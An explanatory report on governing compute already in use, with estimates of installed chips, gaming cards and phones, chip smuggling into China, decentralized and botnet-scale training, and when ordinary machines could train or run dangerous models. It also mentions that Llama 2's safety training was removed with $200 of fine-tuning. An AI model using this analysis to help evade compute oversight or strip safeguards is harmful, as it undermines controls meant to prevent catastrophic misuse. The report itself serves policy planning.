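# Bringing existing computers under oversight: turnover, retrofits, confiscation and the time available

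## What oversight of all computing would mean, and why machines already sold matter

Compute governance uses rules about computing hardware ("compute") to influence who can build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It includes export controls on AI chips, requirements that cloud companies report large customers, and proposed international limits on training new models. Nearly all of these measures apply to specialized chips in data centers, not to phones, home computers, gaming cards or ordinary servers. Billions of these everyday machines are already in use, and their owners can run any AI software that fits on them without anyone else knowing.

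Universal compute oversight, a regime that could detect or prevent dangerous AI work on any computer able to do it, would close that gap. No government operates such a regime. It would exempt most machines at any given time, including any phone that cannot do dangerous work. The number of machines it must cover depends on how much computing the dangerous work takes, and that amount is falling.

### Why regulators look to computing

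An AI developer needs data, algorithms and compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compared the three and found compute the easiest to regulate. Once data and algorithms are public, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. But a chip is a physical object, so whoever holds it can keep others from using it.

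Large collections of chips are also hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, the data-center AI chips made by the American company Nvidia, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage or cooling. Regulators can count chips and look up their speeds. Very few firms make them. As of 2024, according to Sastry and colleagues, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-center GPUs (graphics processing units, originally built to draw images and now used for most AI computation). One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, built the lithography machines TSMC depends on.

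*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations advisory brief, describes two ways governments can use these properties. They can control where hardware goes or change its design.

### Units, thresholds and monitoring

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Engineers measure the size of a training run in total FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. One H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at its rated peak, and an "H100-equivalent" is that same speed from any hardware. The table shows how long familiar machines would take to perform 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than it took to train several well-known models of 2025. The speeds for the phone and the gaming card are accurate only to the nearest power of ten.

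| Machine | Peak speed, FLOP per second | Time to perform 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Recent phone | 10^12 | 32,000 years |
| High-end gaming card | 10^14 | 320 years |
| One H100 | 10^15 | 32 years |
| Data center with 20,000 H100s | 2 × 10^19 | 14 hours |

Real training is slower, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Sastry and colleagues assume chips run at 30% of peak speed in one of their cost estimates. Small machines linked together fall even further below peak speed, because they have little memory and slow connections.

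The figures above are for training, the process that makes a model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) takes 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, while running the finished model, called inference, takes only a few. A regime that aims only to stop people from making a dangerous model can therefore concentrate on large clusters. If such a model already exists and copies have spread, the regime has to deal with every machine that can run one.

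Barnett defines "dangerous" models broadly, to include those that can directly cause catastrophic harm, those that can substantially help to build such a model, and those that someone could modify into either kind. The definition is deliberately broad because a model that automates AI research may look harmless and still lead within months to a harmful one.

Most proposals to prevent such models set a training threshold, a total FLOP count above which legal rules apply. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 for models trained on biological sequence data. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets much lower thresholds. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit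 that favors a halt to frontier AI development. The treaty would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

At 30% of peak speed, 16 H100s need nearly seven years to perform 10^24 FLOP, so secretly violating the ban with a cluster within the size limit would be very slow. The same chips reach 10^22 FLOP in 24 days, so below the size limit, compliance with the duty to seek approval depends on the owner's honesty or some other means of detection.

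To check what a chip does, an overseer needs a governance feature, which is hardware or firmware (low-level software built into a device) that lets an outside party check or limit where the chip is or what it runs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) reports that such features could disclose the quantity of compute used, the training data or the training technique without exposing the model. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) reports that current commercial GPUs have no trustworthy way to monitor usage, and that vendors cannot see how a chip is used once it ships. Almost every privately owned computer is an unmonitored machine, meaning one whose location and AI workloads no overseer can check.

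### New machines and machines already sold

A government can act on new computers or on those already in use. New computers come from a handful of factories. A law can require manufacturers to build in a governance feature and record the first buyer, and manufacturers have strong reasons to comply. The installed base, meaning all the computers already sold and still working, has billions of owners, most of whom never registered anything.

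Suppose a law requires a governance feature in every gaming card made from January 2028. On the day it takes effect, overseers can check none of the cards in use. The share they can check rises only as people buy new cards and discard old ones, unless the government deals with the old ones directly. An old card loses none of its speed, and better algorithms make it more useful for AI work than when it was sold.

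Barnett judges that tracking new AI chips is considerably easier than tracking those already sold. Scher and colleagues treat the two separately, relying on the concentrated supply chain for new chips and listing supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, power monitoring, intelligence work, inspections and whistleblowers for existing ones. The list is long even though AI chips are the easier part of existing computing to oversee, since a fairly small number of large data centers hold most of the world's AI chips by performance.

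Even there, tracking a high percentage of chips may not be enough. Barnett points out that the regime has failed if the untracked chips could support one large training run, however small a share of the total they are. Smuggled chips are a particular worry because they leave few formal records. An equivalent search for home computers, phones and gaming cards would have to start with almost no records.

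### What rules for data centers leave out

Consumer machines were left out deliberately. Sastry and colleagues advise governments to exclude small-scale and non-AI computing, partly because monitoring it would intrude on private life. They estimate that fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 were high-end data-center AI chips. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would have cost at least $100 million at the cloud prices of the time, so a threshold at that level affects only large companies. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the policy institute IAPS, notes that US export controls also largely exempt gaming GPUs, although some of them suit compute-intensive work.

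Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that if governments follow this advice, many AI capabilities, including risky ones, "will become increasingly achievable using 'ungovernable' compute."

Several trends push in that direction. Better methods and data reduce the computing needed for a given capability each year. Estimates of this algorithmic progress cited by Barnett range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 per year. Hardware also improves, so a dollar buys more operations each year. Better methods for splitting a training run between sites would let developers do without one large, visible data center.

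A threshold on training compute already misses much of the capability gained through fine-tuning, distillation and longer running time at inference. Researchers cited by Sastry and colleagues spent $200 and used a single GPU to fine-tune away the safety training of Llama 2 Chat, a model whose weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) Meta had published. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that such fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, typically takes under 1% of the original computing. The paper also lists longer running time and distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one.

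Better algorithms also help the owners of large clusters, so the most capable models will probably still come from a few companies that governments can regulate. Controlling the largest clusters may be enough when the danger comes from one actor being ahead of others, as with a military advantage. But some dangers come from a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen. Progress at the frontier does not stop such an ability from reaching smaller machines, and can only help others prepare. Sastry and colleagues accept this, and recommend using the governable machines to develop defenses before the risky capabilities spread.

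### Whether oversight must reach every device

The argument for eventually overseeing all computing rests on three premises: some level of AI capability is catastrophic in the wrong hands, defenses do not fully neutralize it, and the amount of computing it requires keeps falling. If they hold, the smallest machine that suffices shrinks from a data center to a rack of servers and eventually to a gaming card. To keep preventing the harm, a regime has to extend its oversight to these smaller machines.

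Barnett describes the early part of that descent, in which governments would lower the training threshold and then reduce the size of cluster that people may keep unmonitored. He does not extend these limits to all computers. If a single consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model, he thinks compute-based governance would likely become infeasible. An interview summary, *On the compute governance era and what has to come after*, estimates that home computers will suffice in a decade or two, and calls tracking them all at that point impractical and invasive. The companion website to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a limit of about eight unmonitored H100s per person and concedes that the period in which AI needs enormous computing power "won't last forever." These sources largely share the premises of those who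 advocate universal oversight, but disagree with them about whether anyone could carry it out. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists as an open research question what the ability to halt AI would look like in a world where consumer hardware is enough.

The need to oversee ordinary computers could also arise suddenly. If someone publishes or steals the weights of a dangerous model, those computers would only have to run the model, not train it. Barnett considers it very likely that such a model would run on a cluster small enough to escape monitoring.

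Others reject the conclusion. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040*, a proposal known as Plan A in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, largely by controlling AI chips. Critics called it a surveillance state. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an Astral Codex Ten blog essay defending the plan, replies that nobody would need a license for a laptop. It cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would require linking 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, and argues that no government could do this in secret. If production of consumer hardware were on course to double from its current level, the plan would limit sales through tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they cannot train AI.

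This account is persuasive for the present, but whether it holds in the future depends on how much algorithms improve. If the computing needed for a model of today's frontier capability falls a hundredfold, the same estimate becomes 0.05 to 0.1% of the world's machines, which would be much easier to enlist without being noticed. Both remedies also apply only to new hardware, so they would leave every phone and computer sold before the redesign unchanged.

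Another objection is that controls become riskier as they become more severe. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument, though it accepts some export controls and customer checks. Scher and colleagues, and Yudkowsky and Soares, would restrict AI research as well as hardware. If the research restrictions worked, the amount of computing required would stop falling, and small machines might never need oversight.

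Planning for machines already in use can start without settling this dispute. Before choosing a means, the planner needs to know how many machines of each kind exist, how fast they are, and roughly when each kind will become able to train or run a dangerous model. Waiting for replacement costs least, and its speed depends on the half-life of the device class, which is the time it takes for half of the machines of that kind now in use to stop working or be scrapped. A retrofit adds a governance feature to a machine already in use, through software, firmware or extra equipment. Governments could also require registration, buy machines back or confiscate them. Any of these has to finish before the machines become dangerous, so a ten-year program would be fast enough for machines that are fifteen years from that point but too slow for machines that are three years from it.

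## Counting the machines and their computing power

Nobody keeps a register of the world's computers, but analysts can estimate the stock of AI chips fairly closely because a few companies sell nearly all of them and report their revenue. For most other machines, the practical method is to multiply yearly sales by the number of years a typical machine stays in use, and the result could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The AI chip figures in the table are for the end of 2025, and the other rows are rough estimates for 2026.

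| Class | Units in use | Typical unit: speed in H100-equivalents; memory | Total, H100-equivalents | Main holders | Existing records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips in data centers | 21 million | 0.2 to 2.5; 16 to 288 GB | 20 million sold, 12 to 16 million running | Five US companies own 71% | Sales, customs and power records |
| Small clusters of AI chips | Unknown (part of the row above) | Up to a few hundred per cluster | 200,000 for each 1% of the AI chip stock | Smaller companies, universities, buyers of smuggled chips | Invoices, often none after resale |
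| Gaming cards | 200 million | 0.03; 8 GB | 6 million | Households, internet cafés, small firms | Shop receipts, some warranty registrations |
| Game consoles | 150 million | 0.01; 16 GB | 1.5 million | Households | Online accounts that show serial numbers |
| PCs | 1.5 billion | 0.002; 8 to 16 GB | 3 million | Households and employers | Software activations, company inventories |
| Ordinary servers | 70 million | 0.003; hundreds of GB | 200,000 | Cloud companies, other firms, governments | Company inventories |
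| Phones | 5 billion | 0.001; 4 to 8 GB | 5 million | Individuals | Equipment numbers that mobile networks can read |
| Embedded chips | 100 billion | Under 0.000001; under 1 MB | Under 100,000 | Owners of cars, appliances and industrial equipment | None for individual chips |

The phone estimate multiplies 1.2 billion sales a year by a little over four years of use, which gives about 5 billion phones. At a thousandth of an H100 each, they equal about 5 million H100s. The other estimates assume yearly sales of about 250 million PCs, each used for six years, and of 40 million desktop gaming cards and 14 million servers, each used for five. The console row counts only the current generation. The typical gaming card is slower than the high-end card described earlier because most owners have a mid-range or older model.

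The total also depends on which kind of arithmetic is counted. Many recent phones and laptops contain a neural processor, a circuit for running AI models, which manufacturers rate at tens of trillions of 8-bit operations per second. Including these operations could raise the phone total several times. But neural processors are built for inference and add little to a phone's capacity for training.

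There are about 3% as many gaming cards as phones and PCs combined, yet on these figures the cards have more computing power than all the phones. Embedded chips outnumber everything else but add very little computing power. A planner could therefore leave out most of the world's chips and still cover nearly all of its computing power.

### The stock of AI chips

*AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI, covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It draws on financial reports, company disclosures and analysts' estimates. Epoch calculates how many H100s a chip is equivalent to by dividing the chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Using 16-bit operations instead would barely change the ratios between chips, because the H100 and most other chips perform about half as many of those per second. Epoch does not subtract retired chips, and it leaves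 out gaming cards and chips for self-driving cars.

The unit counts in Epoch AI's quarterly table add up to about 21 million chips sold from 2022 until partway through the last quarter of 2025, with the computing power of about 18 million H100s. Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips make up an eighth of the units but more than a third of the computing power, so an inspector who found only the newest chips would account for a large part of the total.

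By the end of 2025 the total had reached about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chips take time to install, so Epoch estimates that 16 million were running if installation took three months and 12 million if it took six.

Epoch AI's regression on quarterly sales since 2022 gives growth of 3.3 times a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Its newer estimate, from October 2026, is that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after a roughly sixfold surge in 2023. Epoch also estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, which implies that about 13 million H100-equivalents were added that year. If sales in 2026 were 2.5 times larger, they added about 33 million, bringing the stock at the end of 2026 to a little over 50 million.

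At that pace, chips less than a year old provide more than half of all AI computing power at the end of any year. A governance feature in every new AI chip would soon cover most of that computing power. The older chips would still work, however, and 20 million H100-equivalents is about a hundred times what the largest known training run needed.

That run trained Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Running at 30% of peak speed, about 190,000 H100s could perform that many operations in 100 days.

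### Who owns them and who uses them

Five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone held about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies held just over 5% of the total, not counting smuggled chips or computing rented abroad.

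Five companies own most of the world's AI chips and could report them within weeks. Counting the rest would take far more work. Nearly a quarter of the stock, almost 5 million H100-equivalents, belongs to other owners, including smaller cloud companies, businesses that buy their own chips for control or privacy, government-backed projects and, as Epoch AI notes, research organizations such as the US national laboratories.

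The owner of a chip often does not decide what it runs. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | Computing power in use, H100-equivalents | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
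| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The median estimates for the five leading developers add up to 6.1 million chips, between 38% and 51% of the AI chips then running worldwide. Epoch thinks the true share was probably under half, so an overseer who watched only these developers would probably have missed more than half of the chips. The rest ran recommendation systems, other developers' language models, openly published models, and AI for images, biology and robotics.

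About 72% of AI compute since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including chips China makes itself, according to customs-based estimates listed on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page in late 2026. Most of this compute is in conspicuous buildings. The size of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and by mid-2026 an Amazon site in Indiana that Anthropic uses had about 700,000 H100-equivalents. By November 2026, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee was larger.

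### Small clusters and smuggled chips

Records quickly become sparser below the largest sites. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a public dataset of more than 500 AI supercomputers that covers only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity. No comparable list exists for clusters of a few dozen chips in university basements or company server rooms. If 1% of the stock at the end of 2025 was in clusters of 16 H100-equivalents, the limit in the draft treaty, there would have been 12,500 such clusters.

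Smuggled chips are even harder to count, because the people who hold them have reason to destroy any records. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in violation of US export controls, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median, which corresponds to about 466,000 physical chips, is roughly 3% of the world stock and a third of China's.

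Epoch reached this number by two routes. One estimates how many chips were diverted from legitimate trade. Indictments and press investigations describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, equal to 282,000 H100s. Two cases dominate the list. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company. Reporters found that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found about 86,000 when it checked Megaspeed's sites. Epoch reduces the total from all reported cases to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then assumes that investigators have uncovered about a quarter of all diversion. This gives a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

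The other method starts with China's gray market, where selling the chips is legal. Epoch multiplies the number of sellers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by yearly sales of roughly 200 to 12,000 chips each. It then adds an allowance for buyers who import directly, which gives a median estimate of 700,000 chips.

The two results agree fairly well, but both depend on guesses about how much goes undetected. Detection rates of 10% and 80% are both plausible, and they imply totals that differ by a factor of eight. Earlier estimates are somewhat lower. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk put the total at 452,000 H100-equivalents, building on work by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

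The median estimate of the number of smuggled chips is enough to perform the operations of the largest known training run in about a month if the chips were used together, but nobody has them all together. One seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. At 30% of peak speed, 300 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's proposed ban threshold, in a little over four months. Enforcers in China would have to find hundreds or thousands of purchases of about this size, most of which do not appear in public records.

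### Why raw speed is misleading for scattered machines

Phones, PCs, gaming cards and consoles together have a theoretical computing power of about 15 million H100-equivalents, not far below that of the AI chip stock at the end of 2025. In practice, they could not be used as 15 million H100s, mainly because of their limited memory and connections.

Training a model by the usual methods takes about 16 bytes of memory for each parameter, or weight. A model of 100 billion parameters therefore needs 1.6 terabytes, which would take 20 H100s with 80 GB each, 200 typical gaming cards, or 400 phones with 4 GB free on each.

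The machines must also keep their copies of the model the same. In the simplest scheme, each group of machines works on different data, and the groups exchange corrections to the parameters after every step. At 2 bytes per parameter, one set of corrections for this model is 200 GB. Chips inside an Nvidia server can send each other that much in under a second, but a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second needs 22 hours, and a training run has many thousands of steps. Developers can reduce the traffic by letting each group take hundreds of steps between exchanges and by compressing what they send. These methods have made training over the internet possible, but participants still need enough memory to hold their part of the model.

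Limited availability reduces the usable computing power by another large factor. A phone can work hard only while it is charging, and it slows down when it gets hot. PCs go to sleep when idle, and gamers want their graphics cards in the evening. A machine that is free for eight hours a day contributes, on average, at most a third of its rated speed.

Electricity is less of an obstacle when gaming cards are spread across households. The Indiana data center draws about 1.1 gigawatts, or 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Matching one H100 takes about 33 typical gaming cards, which together draw between 5 and 6 kilowatts. A project with a million H100-equivalents of gaming cards would need more than 5 gigawatts, but each household's share would be less than an electric kettle draws, and the wiring is already in place.

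In *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference*, Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) estimate that Americans own 70 to 80 million PCs and Macs with AI accelerators, most of them idle for most of the day. They argue that using these computers would add 30 to 40% to the country's usable inference capacity without new data centers or grid connections. They measure capacity partly in watts, which favors small machines. If each of 75 million computers could perform 40 trillion 8-bit operations per second, a good rating for a recent laptop, together they would equal 1.5 million H100s, or about 13% of the AI chips then running in the United States.

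The proposal avoids most of the difficulties of training because each computer runs a finished model by itself. A small machine can be better at this than its calculating speed suggests. To produce each word or word fragment, a computer must read most of the model's parameters, so its memory speed often matters more than its calculating speed. An H100 calculates about 1,000 times as fast as a good phone but reads its memory only about 50 times as fast. Data centers recover much of their advantage by serving many users at once, which someone running a single copy of a dangerous model does not need to do.

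Dunnmon and colleagues report that models with fewer than 20 billion parameters correctly answered 88.7% of a large set of everyday chat and reasoning questions, and that such models run at conversational speed on a single high-end laptop or phone. Cloud chips had a modest advantage in energy efficiency, at least 1.4 times on the same models. Epoch's new index for inference goes beyond raw operations to include memory and the links between chips. It shows capacity for running AI agents growing 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for 8-bit computing power.

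A planner therefore needs separate counts for training and for running models. The figure of 15 million H100-equivalents greatly overestimates how much consumer hardware is usable for training. The number of machines matters more than their combined speed for running a model small enough to fit in memory, and that number is at least in the hundreds of millions.

Industry is encouraging owners to use these machines for AI. *AI beyond data centres* (2025), a report by the consultancy Access Partnership, predicts that by 2030 data centers will be unable to meet the demand for inference, with a shortfall equal to 130% of the capacity now planned. It recommends running models on billions of phones, PCs and connected devices. Dunnmon and colleagues want tax breaks for companies that move inference to users' machines. If such policies succeed, AI software on a home computer will be too common to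 serve as a warning sign.

### Training across separate sites

Developers have trained models across separate sites, but so far only on a small scale. The largest successful decentralized run has reached about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, according to Astral Codex Ten. For the largest known run, 0.1% is about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half the level at which the draft treaty would ban training. The participants also used specialized AI chips rather than consumer hardware. Large companies have a different reason to divide their runs, because a single site may not be able to get enough power, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. Their sites would be large data centers with fast private links, so their success would be little evidence that home computers could do the same.

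Plan A estimates that one frontier training run would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, far more than anyone has tried to use. Astral Codex Ten reports the figure without the device speeds or losses behind it, but the counts above allow a rough check. Phones, PCs and gaming cards hold about 14 million H100-equivalents. If the devices used had average computing power, 5 to 10% of them would provide 0.7 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents, four to seven times the 190,000 H100s needed to do the largest known run in 100 days.

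That margin has to cover every loss from spreading the work across machines. If the machines are available for only a third of the day, that accounts for a factor of three, leaving a factor of about two for slow connections and small memories. The real losses are probably much larger, so the estimate looks too low for average machines. This supports Plan A's conclusion that nobody could do it in secret.

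But an organizer would choose machines that are faster than average. A high-end gaming card has between a tenth and a third of the speed of an H100, so the same 0.7 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents could come from 2 to 14 million such cards. That is at most 0.2% of the world's phones and PCs. Criminals have built botnets, networks of computers they control without the owners' knowledge, of several million machines. Many owners would notice a card running at full power for months, and slow home connections would remain a serious obstacle. Even so, reading the 5 to 10% figure as the share of devices an organizer would need makes the risk look too small.

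The stock of consumer machines is growing slowly. Astral Codex Ten expects its total computing power to double by the mid-2030s, unless AI speeds up the economy. By the estimates here, AI chips overtook consumer machines in total speed in 2025 or 2026. Any increase in what consumer machines can do over the next few years will come mostly from tasks needing less compute.

### Gaming cards gathered in one place

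A government or company could avoid the slow connections by buying gaming cards and installing them in a data center. The IAPS study simulated this for Chinese buyers through 2035. High-end gaming cards suit the purpose because they cost less than a tenth as much as data-center chips and offer three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar.

The study considers three scenarios. In the baseline, buyers import cards legally and limit their purchases to avoid provoking tighter US controls. In the massive investment scenario, they buy as many as they can while keeping broad access to the market. IAPS considers this implausible, since the US government would probably respond, and treats it as an upper bound. In the improved enforcement scenario, buyers have less access to legal imports and must smuggle some of their cards.

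Over ten years, a well-funded effort could gather hundreds of thousands of gaming cards, or even millions. Better policy and enforcement would cut that number to about a third. IAPS estimates that data-center chips would train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025 and five times as fast in 2035. A million gaming cards would therefore match about 330,000 data-center chips in 2025, or 200,000 in 2035. These ratios assume purpose-built facilities and substantial engineering to solve problems with software and the shape of the cards, so they do not apply to cards in people's homes.

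IAPS concluded that a developer with such a stockpile could quickly reproduce GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and within five years could match the computing that IAPS expected OpenAI to use for GPT-5. The stockpile would not be enough to keep up with the most advanced models. Chinese workshops were already refitting gaming cards with more memory, and resellers were reportedly stockpiling them.

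According to the study, whether anyone would make the larger effort depended mainly on how many AI chips China could make, and also on smuggling and access to foreign cloud services. Since then, smugglers have brought in hundreds of thousands of data-center chips, which reduces the need for gaming cards as substitutes. Huawei has also overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output range from a few hundred thousand advanced chips, in the public US figures that Dunnmon and colleagues cite, to about 800,000 in Epoch's table. As of April 2026, Nvidia was preparing to sell China its H200, which is faster than the chips it could sell there before. Each of these developments makes a Chinese stockpile of gaming cards less likely than it seemed when IAPS wrote the study.

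If a treaty or national law put every AI chip under supervision, gaming cards would be the obvious replacement for anyone trying to avoid it. A million cards is only about 0.5% of those in use, and a buyer could collect that many secondhand, from sellers who never registered them, without importing any new ones.

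## Estimating when ordinary machines become dangerous

An ordinary computer becomes dangerous once its owner could use it either to train a dangerous model (the training route) or to run one that someone else trained (the inference route). The inference route requires that the developer has published the model's weights or a thief has copied them. Running a model takes much less computing than training one, so most machines will probably become dangerous by the inference route first, often years earlier.

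Researchers can estimate dates for the training route from the speed of the machines and the rate of algorithmic progress. The inference route depends mostly on when somebody first makes a dangerous model and whether its weights get out, and nobody can calculate either in advance. Researchers can, however, measure how long capabilities take to spread from the best models to models that fit on a home computer.

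### When a machine could train a dangerous model

Let C be the FLOP that training a dangerous model would take today, and let a be algorithmic progress, the factor by which that requirement falls each year. After t years the requirement is C/a^t. A machine with effective speed F, running for a time T, performs F × T operations. Setting the two quantities equal and solving for t gives the crossing time:

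years = ln(C / (F × T)) / ln(a)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. F stays fixed because a machine already sold does not get faster.

Suppose C is 10^26 FLOP and the run lasts one year. Nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model takes, so this value of C is only an assumption. A high-end gaming card at 10^14 FLOP per second performs 3.2 × 10^21 operations in a year, so the requirement has to fall by a factor of about 32,000 before one card is enough. If it falls sixfold each year, that takes ln(32,000)/ln(6), or 5.8 years. The table gives the same calculation for other machines and for three rates of progress, assuming every machine runs at peak speed.

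| Machine | FLOP in one year | Years at a = 3 | Years at a = 6 | Years at a = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 H100s, a large gray-market order | 9.5 × 10^24 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 16 H100s, the draft treaty's limit | 5.0 × 10^23 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| One H100 | 3.2 × 10^22 | 7.3 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| High-end gaming card | 3.2 × 10^21 | 9.4 | 5.8 | 2.5 |
| Recent phone | 3.2 × 10^19 | 13.6 | 8.4 | 3.7 |

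Because the dates depend on the logarithm of speed, large differences in speed become small differences in time. The gaming card is 160 times slower than the 16 H100s, but at sixfold progress it crosses the line less than three years after them. A tenfold change in C, F or T moves any date in the table by 2.1 years at a = 3, 1.3 years at a = 6 and about 0.6 years at a = 60. Chips that run at 30% of peak speed cross 1.1, 0.7 or 0.3 years later than the table shows at those same rates. A planner can therefore use rough figures for the machines, but an error in the rate of progress can change the answer by a factor of three or four.

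The dates mark the start of a year-long training run, so the model would exist a year later. An owner would often finish sooner by waiting for better algorithms and then training for a shorter time. If algorithms improve by a factor of a each year, the run that finishes earliest lasts 1/ln(a) years, which is eleven months at threefold progress and three months at sixtyfold. Overseers would have little time to notice a three-month run.

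Memory limits could further delay when smaller machines become dangerous, since the formula counts only operations. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, 16 H100s with 80 GB each can train a model of up to 80 billion parameters, a gaming card with 32 GB can train one of 2 billion, and a phone with 4 GB free can train one of 250 million. A dangerous model would have to fit within the smaller machines' limits, or developers would have to find ways to train with much less memory, so the phone's dates are best read as the earliest possible. Linking many machines adds memory as well as speed, but with the heavy losses already described.

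### How much computing leading models take

An assumption of 10^26 FLOP is now less arbitrary because one leading developer has disclosed roughly how much it uses. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on how the company's Claude models had improved. According to a summary of his post, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Outside estimates had been much higher.

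The next day, backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong note *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure bad news for any international agreement that relies on verifying compute. The figure covers all stages of training, and many of the models took considerably less. Plan A, for instance, would make algorithmic advances public, on the reasoning that overseers would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier training takes less compute than the plan assumed, smaller clusters can exploit those advances, and unmonitored ones may already be able to.

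Vladimir Nesov, replying in the same thread, pointed out that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have taken more. He guesses that Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that methods developed since then have cut the requirement to about a third. If he is right, matching Fable 5 now takes about 10^26 FLOP, and the table can be read as a rough forecast of when each machine could reproduce one of the leading models of 2026. A planner who thinks such models are not yet dangerous should use a larger C. At 10^28 FLOP, the gaming card's dates move to 13.6, 8.4 and 3.7 years, the same as the phone's dates in the table.

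### Three measurements of algorithmic progress

The rates in the table come from three studies that differ mainly in what parts of AI development they count. The lowest and highest rates are the ends of the range that Barnett cites.

Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance falls to about a third each year. They compared how much computing was used to train language models from 2012 to 2023 with how well each model predicted text. Their estimate covers pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, but not later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for solving problems or for behaving as a good assistant.

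The later stages have since become a large source of progress. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, does not depend on reinforcement learning. Faisal reports an example from the post. OpenAI's models GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses, between 0.902 and 0.904, yet they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A rate calculated from loss alone would have missed most of the improvement from GPT-4o to o3, so threefold is probably too low for capability as a whole.

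The index Kaplan used is a version of Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which is also the basis of the sixfold estimate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and others, models a system's score as k × log(F) + b, where F is now the FLOP used in training, k is the benefit of more computing and b is the quality of the algorithms. The researchers estimated k by comparing models of different sizes from the same family, which share their algorithms. They then used k to calculate b for every other model and see how quickly b rose.

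The result is very sensitive to k. Suppose b rises by 8 points in a year. If ten times more computing adds 10 points, the better algorithms are equivalent to 6.3 times more computing. If it adds only 6 points, they are equivalent to more than 21 times more. The estimate of k comes from 12 models across three generations of Meta's Llama, so the sixfold figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

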